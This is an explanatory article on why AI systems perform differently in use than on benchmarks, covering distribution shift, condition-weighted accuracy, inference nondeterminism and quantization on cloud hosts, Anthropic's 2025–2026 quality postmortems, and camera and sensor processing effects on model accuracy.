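# Why AI systems are harder to evaluate in use than in the lab

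## What changes when an AI system leaves the lab?

AI evaluation measures how well an artificial intelligence system does its job. Most of it happens before release, in controlled settings. Developers run a model (the trained program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output) on a collection of test cases and count how many outputs are right. When the system is then used in a hospital, a car, a watch or a data centre, the inputs, equipment and people differ from those in the test, and the results often differ too. People usually worry that the results will be worse, but they can also be better, for instance because the test contained harder cases than the job does.

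### What a benchmark score estimates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. In MNIST, for example, the task is to name the handwritten digit in a small grey image. The score is the share of correct answers, and current methods reach about 99.87%. The benchmark format comes largely from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which in the late 1980s needed a way to judge whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), DARPA settled on concrete tasks, public training data and test data that was not used in training.

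A benchmark score is an average. For a model $f$ and $n$ test cases, each an input $x_i$ with a correct answer $y_i$, the measured error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the scoring rule, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Nobody cares much about those particular $n$ cases. The quantity of interest is the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average over all the cases that the same source could produce.

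Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify treating the measured error as an estimate of the expected error. The test cases must be independent of the model, so developers cannot have trained on them. There must be enough test cases, and they must be drawn independently from a single distribution, meaning one stable mix of cases. Even when all three conditions hold, the estimate covers only the mix that supplied the test cases. A buyer who applies it to a new site also assumes that future cases there will come from the same mix, and the estimate may be wrong if they don't.

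*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) treats the move out of the lab as a matter of external validity, which is whether evidence from the lab extends to the people, circumstances, time periods and workflows of actual use. It warns that the standard procedure, randomly splitting one dataset into training and test portions, does little to check this. Any quirk of the dataset appears in both portions, so a model that has learned the quirk scores well.

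Even a small change in where test data comes from can lower a model's accuracy substantially. ImageNet is a large set of web photographs that models must sort into 1,000 classes. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it, following the original collection procedure, and models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images. One possible explanation was overuse of the old test set, since researchers had been adapting their designs to it for years. But the gap was narrower for the newer, more accurate models, which is not what overuse would produce, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets were created. The models' ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more strongly than claims about how often any of them will be right. Someone deciding whether to install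 a system also needs to know how often it will be right.

*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, makes a related distinction for language models. Benchmark accuracy is the share of correct answers on the benchmark's exact questions, while generalized accuracy is the share across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the wider population. Even the wider population includes only questions like the benchmark's, which may not be the ones that users type.

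Evaluators rely on benchmarks because nobody can test a system on every possible input in every possible setting. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks as proxies for that impossible test. A benchmark's quality as a proxy depends on how much of the real setting's structure its examples capture.

### The model and the deployed system

A benchmark usually tests a model, but people use a deployed system, which includes the model and its hardware, software, sensors, users and fallbacks. A fallback is what the system does when it cannot continue normally, such as stopping, slowing or handing over to a person. For example, a security system at a warehouse gate might include a camera, compression software, a network link, a model that detects intruders, a threshold for sounding the alarm, and a guard who decides whether to respond.

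These surroundings can make the whole system more or less accurate without changing the model's own score. Suppose the warehouse model misses 5 intruders in every 100. If the guard also watches the video and spots 3 of those 5, the system misses only 2. If no guard is watching and the network link loses one alarm in ten, the system misses between 14 and 15.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for NIST, that models are often part of larger systems and workflows that benchmarks do not currently measure. Their evidence comes from three workshops and a review of 87 papers, so it shows what practitioners find difficult but not how much benchmarks miss.

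The same output can influence a decision heavily or hardly at all, depending on the workflow. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out that people may treat a model's output as one piece of evidence among many, or as a draft decision that someone confirms or revises. They suggest comparing the outcomes of the whole decision process with and without the model. A cheaper option is a shadowing study, in which staff see and assess the outputs but do not act on them. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's ARIA programme also goes beyond the model by combining model testing with red-teaming, in which testers probe for adversarial or malicious use, and with field testing in realistic scenarios with human users.

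Benchmarks sometimes measure something other than what the user wanted. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark results often weren't reliably useful. In education, tools that helped students complete tasks frequently didn't help them remember more later. These cases show that a system can do well on its benchmark without serving the purpose it was bought for, but they can't show how common this is, because successful deployments may be documented less often.

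### Terms for conditions and failures

Six terms describe most of what can differ between the lab and the site.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Operating condition | Any feature of the setting that can change results, such as light, device type, server load or user group | Wet fingers, for a phone's fingerprint reader |
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The stated set of conditions in which a system should work | A robot lawnmower's manual limits it to dry, fenced lawns |
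| Distribution shift | A difference between the mix of inputs on which developers built or tested a system and the mix it meets in use | A spam filter built on office email goes to work on a teenager's inbox |
| Robustness | How well performance holds up as operating conditions change | A barcode scanner reads crumpled labels almost as well as flat ones |
| Failure tolerance | The rate and severity of failure that people accept for a given use | A listener shrugs when a smart speaker plays the wrong song; nobody shrugs at a wrong dose from an infusion pump |
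| Fault tolerance | The ability to keep working when a component breaks | An airliner flies on after losing one engine |

Small, ordinary changes can cause distribution shift. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that will not be accurate in below-freezing weather because it has no training data from such conditions. It also mentions dirt that slowly degrades a sensor, and updates to a sensor's software. Such an update changes the numbers that reach the model even though the scene in front of the camera is the same. A shift that develops over time after release is usually called drift.

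Failure tolerance is a judgement by the people who run or live with a system about how much failure they will accept. A site manager, for example, might accept one missed alarm a year but not one a week. Failure tolerance is easy to confuse with fault tolerance, which is a property of the machine. Engineers can raise fault tolerance by adding a spare camera, but this doesn't change how many missed alarms the manager will accept.

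Robustness should be reported alongside accuracy, because a model can be robust and still perform badly. Much deep-learning research uses a narrow sense of the word, in which a model is robust if its output stays the same when the input changes slightly. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) imagine a classifier that outputs "dogs" for every picture, which is perfectly robust in this sense but useless. In the broader sense used in the table, a model that is right 60% of the time in every kind of weather is also perfectly robust, yet it is less accurate in all of them than a model whose accuracy varies between 70% and 95%.

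### Performance in use as a weighted average

How well a model does at a given site depends on how often each condition occurs there and how well the model does in each:

$$\text{performance in use} = \sum_{c} (\text{share of use in condition } c) \times (\text{performance in condition } c)$$

Zhao and colleagues derive the same sum for errors. They divide all possible inputs into small cells, estimate the failure rate in each cell, and weight it by the operational profile, a software engineering term for how likely each kind of input is to come next.

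Take a camera model that is right 95% of the time by day and 70% of the time at night. If 90% of the test images show daytime scenes, the benchmark score is

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 70\% = 92.5\%$$

At a site where day and night each make up half of the use, the same model gets

$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 70\% = 82.5\%$$

The model is unchanged, but its error rate has more than doubled, from 7.5% to 17.5%, because night is five times as common at the site as in the test set. Accuracy falls by 2.5 percentage points for every ten percentage points of use that move from day to night. A site that closes at dusk gets 95% accuracy, which is better than the benchmark score. An operator can get the same result by excluding night from the operational design domain (ODD). The 24-hour site would then also get 95%, but only for half of its hours, and it would need another arrangement for the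 rest.

A change in the mix of conditions can also change which of two models is better. Suppose a rival model is right 90% of the time by day and 85% at night. It scores 89.5% on the benchmark, below the first model's 92.5%, but at the half-and-half site it scores 87.5% and the first model scores 82.5%. The two models are equally accurate when 75% of use is in the daytime. Rankings on ImageNet held when the images changed, but that isn't guaranteed in general.

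Anyone who knows the separate day and night figures can work out the result for a new site without testing the model again, but the 92.5% alone is not enough. A breakdown by condition is therefore much more useful than a single score, especially as test sets often have the wrong mix for good reasons. Zhao and colleagues note that ordinary accuracy testing assumes the test set matches the operational profile, but developers normally collect balanced training data, with every category well represented, because they want the model to handle all of them and may not know the eventual mix.

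The recalculated score is less certain than the original. If the benchmark contains 1,000 images, only 100 of them are night images, so the night figure has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the day figure. The margin is about 1.6 points for the whole benchmark score and about 4.5 for the half-and-half site, because half of the site's estimate depends on those 100 night images.

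A result for "night" is itself an average over moonlight, street lamps, headlights and rain. Zhao and colleagues wanted to divide inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell had the same correct answer. Even for a toy problem with two-dimensional points, they used a 250-by-250 grid, or 62,500 cells, and they acknowledge that the method is hard to scale to real images. In practice, evaluators choose a few conditions they believe matter, and the quality of the result depends on that choice.

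### What the formula leaves out

The sum leaves out any condition that nobody thought of. Suppose the site is foggy 10% of the time, the rest of the time is split equally between day and night, and the test set contained no fog. The known conditions contribute 74.25 points. Fog contributes anything from 0 to 10, so the true figure lies between 74.25% and 84.25%, and more testing by day or night will not narrow that range. The operator also cannot count on the model to flag the problem because, according to the National Academies chapter, AI models cannot reliably detect when an input falls outside what they trained on.

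Measuring the model's performance at the site would settle the question, but it requires ground truth, the correct answer against which to score each output. Live camera feeds, unlike benchmarks, don't come with these answers. Rao and colleagues list missing ground truth among the main barriers to monitoring, citing research which found that labels after release tend to arrive late, cost a lot or never appear. Without labels, the operator has to assume that the model does as well at night on the site as it did on the benchmark's night-time examples. That assumption could be wrong at a site with poor street lighting, even if the share of night-time use is exactly as planned.

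People also change what they do once a system is in place. A guard who has come to rely on the alarm may stop watching the screen, which changes what happens after the model makes an error. Intruders may learn which corner the camera misses, which changes the mix of inputs. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said that the feedback loop between people and AI systems gets too little attention. Mukundan and colleagues add that a model can predict outcomes accurately without its use improving them, because the effect of acting on predictions depends on how people and institutions respond.

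The system itself may also change. Vendors release new versions and add features, sometimes faster than the organisations using the system can check them, and some systems keep learning after release. Both parts of the formula therefore describe a system at a particular date, and detecting later drift from those figures is a separate task.

The formula also counts all errors equally. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a traffic-light model, where mistaking red for green endangers people but mistaking green for red mostly causes delay. Two sites with the same 82.5% could have very different numbers of dangerous errors. To check a system against a failure tolerance, evaluators have to run the calculation separately for each kind of error that matters.

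### What the AAAI panel said about evaluation

*Future of AI Research* (2025), a report by a 24-member panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), has a chapter on evaluation that mainly criticizes the field for developing solid metrics for individual algorithms but paying less attention to AI systems in real settings, including their use by people who are not AI experts. For generative AI, evaluators mostly test models against benchmarks, which the panel considers insufficient to ensure a successful deployment. When evaluators test whole systems, they try representative uses without aiming for full coverage. The panel wants evaluation to cover usability, legal and ethical compliance, privacy and cost as well as correctness. For systems that assist people, it wants evidence that the person and the system together do better.

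AAAI also surveyed its community and received 475 responses, 67% mainly from academia and 19% from corporate research. Three quarters of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems is impeding research progress, while 8% disagreed and 17% took neither side. Asked about the biggest challenge in evaluation, 40% chose the lack of suitable methods, 26% the black-box nature of the systems, and 18% the cost and time involved. The problem does not seem to be a lack of effort, since 90% reported spending more than 10% of their working time on evaluation, and 30% reported spending more than 30%.

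These are opinions, mostly from people who study AI rather than run it, and the chapter does not give the number who answered each question. The 75% figure also concerns research progress, not performance in use. On a question closer to deployment, only 58% thought that organisations would be reluctant to deploy AI systems without more compelling evaluation methods. The panel read the two answers together as concern that applications are being rushed into use without suitable checks. That reading depends on the panel's stated assumption that weak rigour in research carries over to applications. Respondents who simply expected companies to deploy regardless would have given the same answers.

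A year after the panel, Rao and colleagues still described best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed systems as nascent. In August 2026, NIST announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world impact of AI systems (NIST, 2026). Evaluators can adapt it to systems ranging from statistical models to AI agents.

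## Why does the same model give different results on different cloud servers?

The same language model can give different answers on two cloud hosts, or on one host a minute apart, even when its weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) are identical. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights and any company can host them. The answers vary even though a language model on a cloud server should be among the easiest systems to evaluate, since it doesn't rely on a camera lens that can get dirty and an evaluator can copy its text input exactly.

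Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that a model's name does not identify what a customer gets. They define a hosted service by its model version, provider, request format, context window (how much text it can take in), price, speed, reliability and date. Their data cover the last quarter of 2025 and come from their employer, AI Ping, which measures providers and routes requests to them. Of 29 providers, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Prices were often close to the developer's own, but speed, context window and error handling varied widely. By their calculation, choosing among providers cut the cost of one model by 37.8% compared with buying from its developer. They did not measure whether the cheaper answers were equally accurate.

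### Routing and the prompt template

A request may first reach a router, a service that passes it on to one of several providers, so two different companies may handle the same request if it is sent twice. Within one company, a load balancer assigns each request to a server, and the servers may differ in hardware and settings. Settings sent with a request can also get lost on the way. When the research group Epoch AI tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b through the router OpenRouter, one provider did not receive the correct setting for how much the model should reason, and the model's scores through that provider were the same at all three reasoning levels.

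Before the model receives a user's text, software wraps it in a prompt template, which adds markers for each speaker's turn and sometimes standing instructions. Changing the template therefore changes the model's input. For example, the template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that test runs on either side of midnight could give different answers to as many as 37.6% of prompts. The difference looked like a hardware effect until the researchers held the date constant.

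The inference engine, the software that runs a trained model, can also alter the prompt. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines with a standard reference implementation, using the same weights, chip and prompts. The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where one reasoning model scored 78.5% on the reference and 61.9% on the Ollama engine.

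Most of that 16.6-point gap came from two hidden defaults. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to prompts that the researchers had already formatted, and removing it raised the score by 7.35 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens (words or parts of words). Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points. The two gains add up to more than the gap, so they probably overlap.

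### Rounding and the order of a sum

A language model writes one token at a time. For each one it multiplies and adds billions of numbers to work out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next value after 1 is 1 + 1/128, or about 1.0078. Anything between 1 and the halfway point, about 1.0039, rounds down to 1.

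$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 \rightarrow 1.0078$$

$$(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 \rightarrow 1 + 0.0027 \rightarrow 1$$

In the first line, the two small numbers are added together first, and their sum is just large enough to raise the rounded total. In the second, they are added one at a time, and rounding discards each of them. GPUs, the chips that run most language models, split long sums into pieces and add the pieces in parallel. The split depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the software, so two servers can get slightly different totals from the same weights.

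A change in the probabilities usually doesn't affect the text, because one token is far more probable than the rest, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Both runs used a temperature of 0, a setting that makes the model choose the most probable token, so one answer continued with "know" and the other with "have". Each later token depends on all the earlier ones, so the two answers can then follow different lines of reasoning and reach different conclusions.

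Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was tested on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups in the 16-bit format BF16, but did not vary in a 32-bit format. For models that did not write out long reasoning, the standard deviation was under 2 points. With only 30 problems, each answer that changes between right and wrong moves the score by 3.3 points.

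Using only 32-bit numbers roughly doubles memory use and running time. Cooper and colleagues instead fixed the order of the additions in the model's linear layers, where most of the arithmetic happens. Those layers then gave identical results, down to the last bit, on three types of GPU. Their method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier one by Yuan and colleagues, which stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32.

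### Quantization

Quantization means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. At 16 bits each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes; at 4 bits they take up about 50, so the model fits on fewer chips and usually runs faster. But a 4-bit code has only 16 possible values. If the available values are 0, 0.5, 1 and so on, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 both become 0.5. Some formats reduce this rounding error by giving each small group of weights its own scale.

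Differences in the order in which servers add numbers push scores up or down roughly at random. Quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, alters them in the same way for every request, so averaging many runs does not remove its effect. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, lists hosts that sell GLM-5.2 in 4-bit and 8-bit versions. The highest price is 6.9 times the lowest, but price is a poor guide to precision because both versions are among the three cheapest offers.

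OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with many of its weights already in a 4-bit format, so a host that serves those weights in 4-bit is following the original. Because a 4-bit model is not necessarily degraded, it is more useful to compare a host's precision with the precision the developer recommends.

### Batching, sampling and output parsing

Servers save money by processing several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size changes with demand, and the software splits its sums differently for different sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, even though each user's text is kept separate.

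*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, identifies changes in batch size as the main reason why hosted models vary at a temperature of 0. A common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, is that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines objects that the order is fixed for a given batch size, and that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result. Pape and colleagues' results fit this account. They sent one request at a time, and in most cases an engine's GSM8K score was identical in all 12 repeats.

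Thinking Machines also asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. That software was slower. In a test with a smaller model, it increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

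The next step is sampling, in which the system chooses a token. At temperatures above 0 it draws at random according to the probabilities, so answers vary by design, and hosts differ in which sampling settings they support. Even at temperature 0, tokens can tie exactly for the highest probability. Pape and colleagues found that the reference implementation always picks the tied token with the lowest number, but that in an engine called LMDeploy the choice depends on the timing of parallel calculations.

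Finally, software parses the output. It separates the reasoning from the answer, puts tool requests into a structured form, and stops the text at a length limit. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and found that some providers returned empty or cut-off answers or had lower length limits than they advertised. It counted failed requests as wrong, including those that providers rejected for exceeding a rate limit, so its low scores partly reflect poor availability.

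### How much accuracy hosts lose

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which measures how much of a model's accuracy each provider preserves. An endpoint is the address at which a provider serves a model. Artificial Analysis hosts the official weights itself, following the developer's instructions, and runs the same three tests on its own copy and on each endpoint. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes the current design.

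| Test | Questions | Repeats | Likely reasons for a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (BFCL) | 500 | 3 | Tool limits, faulty parsing or formatting |
| Hard academic questions (HLE) | 250 | 10 | Length limits, reduced reasoning, quantization |
| Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | 25 | 25 | Small context window, cut-off input, empty answers |

The index averages the three ratios of endpoint score to reference score, so 100% means the endpoint matches the reference. An endpoint is at parity if the 95% confidence interval around its result includes 100%.

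The first results varied a lot by model. For GLM-5.2, tight length limits cut the model off before it finished reasoning, and the most restrictive endpoints got half the reference score or less on the academic questions. For gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22% on tool use, against 37% for the reference. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as the reference. The lowest-scoring endpoints for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many tokens as the reference, which suggests that length limits and reduced reasoning lowered their scores more than rounding did.

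The combined figure can hide a serious loss on one test. An endpoint that scores 22% where the reference scores 37% has a ratio of 59%, but if it matches the reference on the other two tests, its combined figure is still about 86%. The tests are also weighted towards hard questions, which makes faults easier to find but probably overstates the loss to an ordinary user. Parity does not prove that two systems are equal, because an endpoint with erratic results has a wider interval and so passes more easily.

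### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

Bugs can also lower a model's quality when a single company serves it, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described in September 2025. Anthropic serves its Claude models on three kinds of chip and aims for the same quality on all of them. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, and the company eventually found three overlapping bugs.

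The first bug was in routing. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for a coming version with a million-token context window. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent many more there, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Someone whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to stay on it. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests was lower on other clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

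Starting on 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally caused a high probability to be assigned to tokens that made no sense in context. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining fault was a compiler bug that an earlier workaround had hidden. Parts of the TPU calculation used 16-bit numbers and other parts 32-bit, so they sometimes gave different results for which token was most probable, and that token could be dropped from consideration. Anthropic worked around this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that this would expose the bug. The bug affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable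 tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and models. It could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in its Haiku 3.5 model, suspected it in two others, and switched to an exact method. It published the share of affected requests only for the routing fault.

Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and trying out changes on small groups first. It said these missed the faults because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

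Averaging may also have made the problem harder to detect. If misrouting made a correct answer 20 percentage points less likely, average accuracy would fall by 0.16 points with 0.8% of requests misrouted, and by 3.2 points with 16% misrouted. A user whose requests all went to the wrong server would see the full 20-point drop. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on production servers.

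### The Claude Code problems of 2026

Complaints about Claude rose again in March 2026. This time the servers were running the models correctly, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April. The causes were three changes to Claude Code and related products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
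- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

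Customers who called the models directly were unaffected, so an evaluator testing Claude that way would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic made the change to reasoning effort deliberately. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and it wrongly thought users would prefer the shorter waits.

The tests were too narrow to catch the problems with the other changes. The deletion bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity, and it got through code reviews, automated tests and staff use. Several weeks of testing found no regressions from the length instruction, but two models later did 3% worse on one evaluation in a broader set.

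### Harmless variation, lost accuracy and the number of repeats

Variation is harmless for many purposes if the wording changes but the share of correct answers does not. Yuan and colleagues found nearly this on MATH500, a larger set of maths problems. In BF16, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers differed somewhere between set-ups, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about 1 point. A server loses accuracy when its average score falls below what the same weights achieve in a sound reference set-up, as happened on the endpoints that scored 22% instead of 37%.

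Some uses need identical output, however. An auditor may have to replay a decision, and a researcher who uses a model to label data wants others to get the same labels. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight models classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. They sent each sentence 100 times through OpenRouter, with the temperature at 0. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within providers, so staying with one provider would not have solved the problem. On the researchers' own hardware, the labels were perfectly reproducible.

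Requiring all 100 attempts to agree is a strict standard. If each label independently had a 1% chance of differing from the usual one, only 37% of sentences would pass. Even the 26% figure could therefore come from a small rate of change per request, though probably a few ambiguous sentences change often and many never do.

To tell lost accuracy from chance, an evaluator can put the same $n$ questions $r$ times to the endpoint and $r$ times to a reference copy. Let $p_i$ be the probability of a correct answer to question $i$, and $v$ the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the questions. If the runs are independent and $v$ is similar on both systems, the standard error of the difference between the two average scores is $\sqrt{2v/(nr)}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ with the usual 95% test, the evaluator needs about

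$$r = \frac{15.7\,v}{n\,d^2}$$

The value of $v$ is 0 if the model always gets the same questions right, and 0.25 if every question is a coin toss. The spread of one reasoning model's AIME scores in Yuan and colleagues' random-sampling tests implies a $v$ of roughly 0.11 to 0.15. With $v = 0.125$, the formula gives these numbers of repeats on each system:

| Questions | To detect a 5-point loss | To detect a 2-point loss | To detect a 1-point loss |
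|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (the size of AIME) | 27 | 164 | 655 |
| 198 (GPQA-Diamond) | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| 500 | 2 | 10 | 40 |

According to Epoch AI, evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times, which is enough to detect a drop in score of 2 to 4 points. Epoch AI's own average scores for gpt-oss-120b ranged from 74% to 80% under different prompts and temperatures, but the differences were not statistically significant. Artificial Analysis originally ran its 25 long-document questions 10 times, which by the same calculation is enough to reliably detect a drop of about 9 points. It now runs them 25 times, which is enough to detect a drop of about 6.

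Repeating a test reduces only random error. Repeats can measure the effect of a quantized model or a bad template more precisely, but they don't show which one caused it. They also have to be independent. With sticky routing, 100 requests in one session may all reach the same faulty server, or all miss it, so an evaluator should spread them over separate sessions and several days.

### What to record

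Pape and colleagues searched recent machine-learning papers for the engine behind each result. Of 2,257 papers that ran open-weight models locally and provided no code, only 36% named it. They recommend different records for different kinds of access:

| How the evaluator reaches the model | What to record |
|---|---|
| Own or rented hardware | Exact weights and precision; engine and version; type of chip; prompt template; sampling settings; optimizations such as caching |
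| One provider's endpoint | Provider; exact model identifier; date; every setting in the request; any revision or system fingerprint that the provider returns |
| Router | All available endpoint details, plus the router and its version, the routing policy, the provider that answered each request, and any retries or fallbacks |

Artificial Analysis publishes this kind of record for its reference copies. For example, its entry for GLM-5.3-Flash lists the exact revision of the weights, the type and number of GPUs (four), the engine version, and the precision of both the weights and the model's working memory. A test record should also include any date in the prompt, the batch size or number of simultaneous requests, the length limit, and the rule for scoring errors and cut-off answers.

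Once a provider changes an endpoint, nobody can rerun a test on the original version. Higton and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the raw responses and as much metadata as is available. With the responses and a score for each question, other people can check the parsing, rescore the answers and compare two hosts question by question, even after the original service has gone.

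## How do cameras, wearables and other sensors change a model's accuracy?

A sensor turns light, sound or pressure into numbers. The model receives only those numbers, so anything that changes them can change its accuracy. An evaluator cannot show exactly the same moment to two cameras the way they can send the same text to two cloud servers.

### The path from the scene to the model

In a security camera, light passes through a lens onto an image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. An image signal processor (ISP), which may be a circuit or a program, turns the raw readings into an ordinary picture. It adjusts brightness and contrast, reduces noise and corrects for the colour of the light (white balance). Software then compresses the picture, and often crops or shrinks it, before the model receives it.

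A smartwatch has a similar chain. It shines light into the skin, measures how much comes back as the blood vessels swell and shrink, and filters the signal. Conditions can change at every stage:

| Stage | What varies | Effect on the model's input |
|---|---|---|
| Scene or body | Light, fog, motion, skin tone | Dark or blurred images; a weaker or noisier pulse signal |
| Lens, optical window or electrode | Dirt, scratches, mounting angle, strap fit | Haze, objects at unfamiliar angles, stray light, poor contact |
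| Sensor | Exposure settings, temperature, ageing | Noise, lost highlights and shadows, readings that creep up or down |
| In-device processing | Firmware version, white balance, noise filter | Different colours, contrast or sharpness for the same scene |
| Compression and resizing | Network speed, file-size limits | Missing fine detail, blocky edges, skipped frames |

Software can undo some of these changes but not others. Suppose two parts of a scene give readings of 0.3 and 0.6 on a sensor whose maximum is 1. Photographers measure exposure in steps that each double the signal, so $e$ extra steps turn a reading $r$ into

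$$r_e = \min(2^e r,\ 1)$$

Suppose two parts of a scene give readings of 0.3 and 0.6 on a sensor that can record at most 1. Raising the exposure by two steps, which multiplies the light by four, should give 1.2 and 2.4, but the sensor records 1 for both. Dividing by four afterwards darkens the picture but gives 0.25 for both parts, so the difference between them is lost. Underexposure does similar damage when rounding turns two dark shades into one. Image-corruption benchmarks add effects such as blur to finished photographs, after this loss has happened.

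### Image processing inside the camera

Camera makers mostly tune the image signal processor (ISP), which turns raw sensor data into pictures, for human viewers. According to *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025), experts traditionally adjust an ISP by looking at a small set of pictures and checking image-quality scores, which does not necessarily give the best results for machine vision. In the object-detection tests in *POS-ISP* (2026), models did worse on pictures from the camera's own ISP than on raw sensor data.

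*RawVLA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of image processing on robot policies, which are models that choose a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. The robots were simulated, so the researchers could hold the scene, task and robot constant and change one processing step at a time. Shifting the white balance cut the average success rate of six policies from 94.9% to about 60%. One policy, PI-0.5, fell only from 97.1% to 96.5%, which the researchers link to the varied images in its training.

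The larger colour shifts were nearly as big as the difference between daylight and the light of an incandescent bulb, and they went in eight colour directions. A real camera would make such an error only if its white balance failed almost completely. Changes in exposure affected accuracy most, and cutting the number of brightness levels did little harm until very few remained.

Better image processing can also recover much of the lost performance without any change to the policy. In simulated low light, PI-0.5 succeeded 59.6% of the time with standard processing and 89.2% with an image signal processor (ISP) that Liu and colleagues trained for the purpose. In normal light the two were about equal, at 96.8% and 96.1%. In extreme low light the trained ISP raised success from 3.6% to only 38.7%, since there was less information left to recover. When the team tested real robot arms in a dim room,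 standard processing gave almost black images and the arms never started moving. With the trained ISP, the arms could finish the tasks, though more slowly than in good light.

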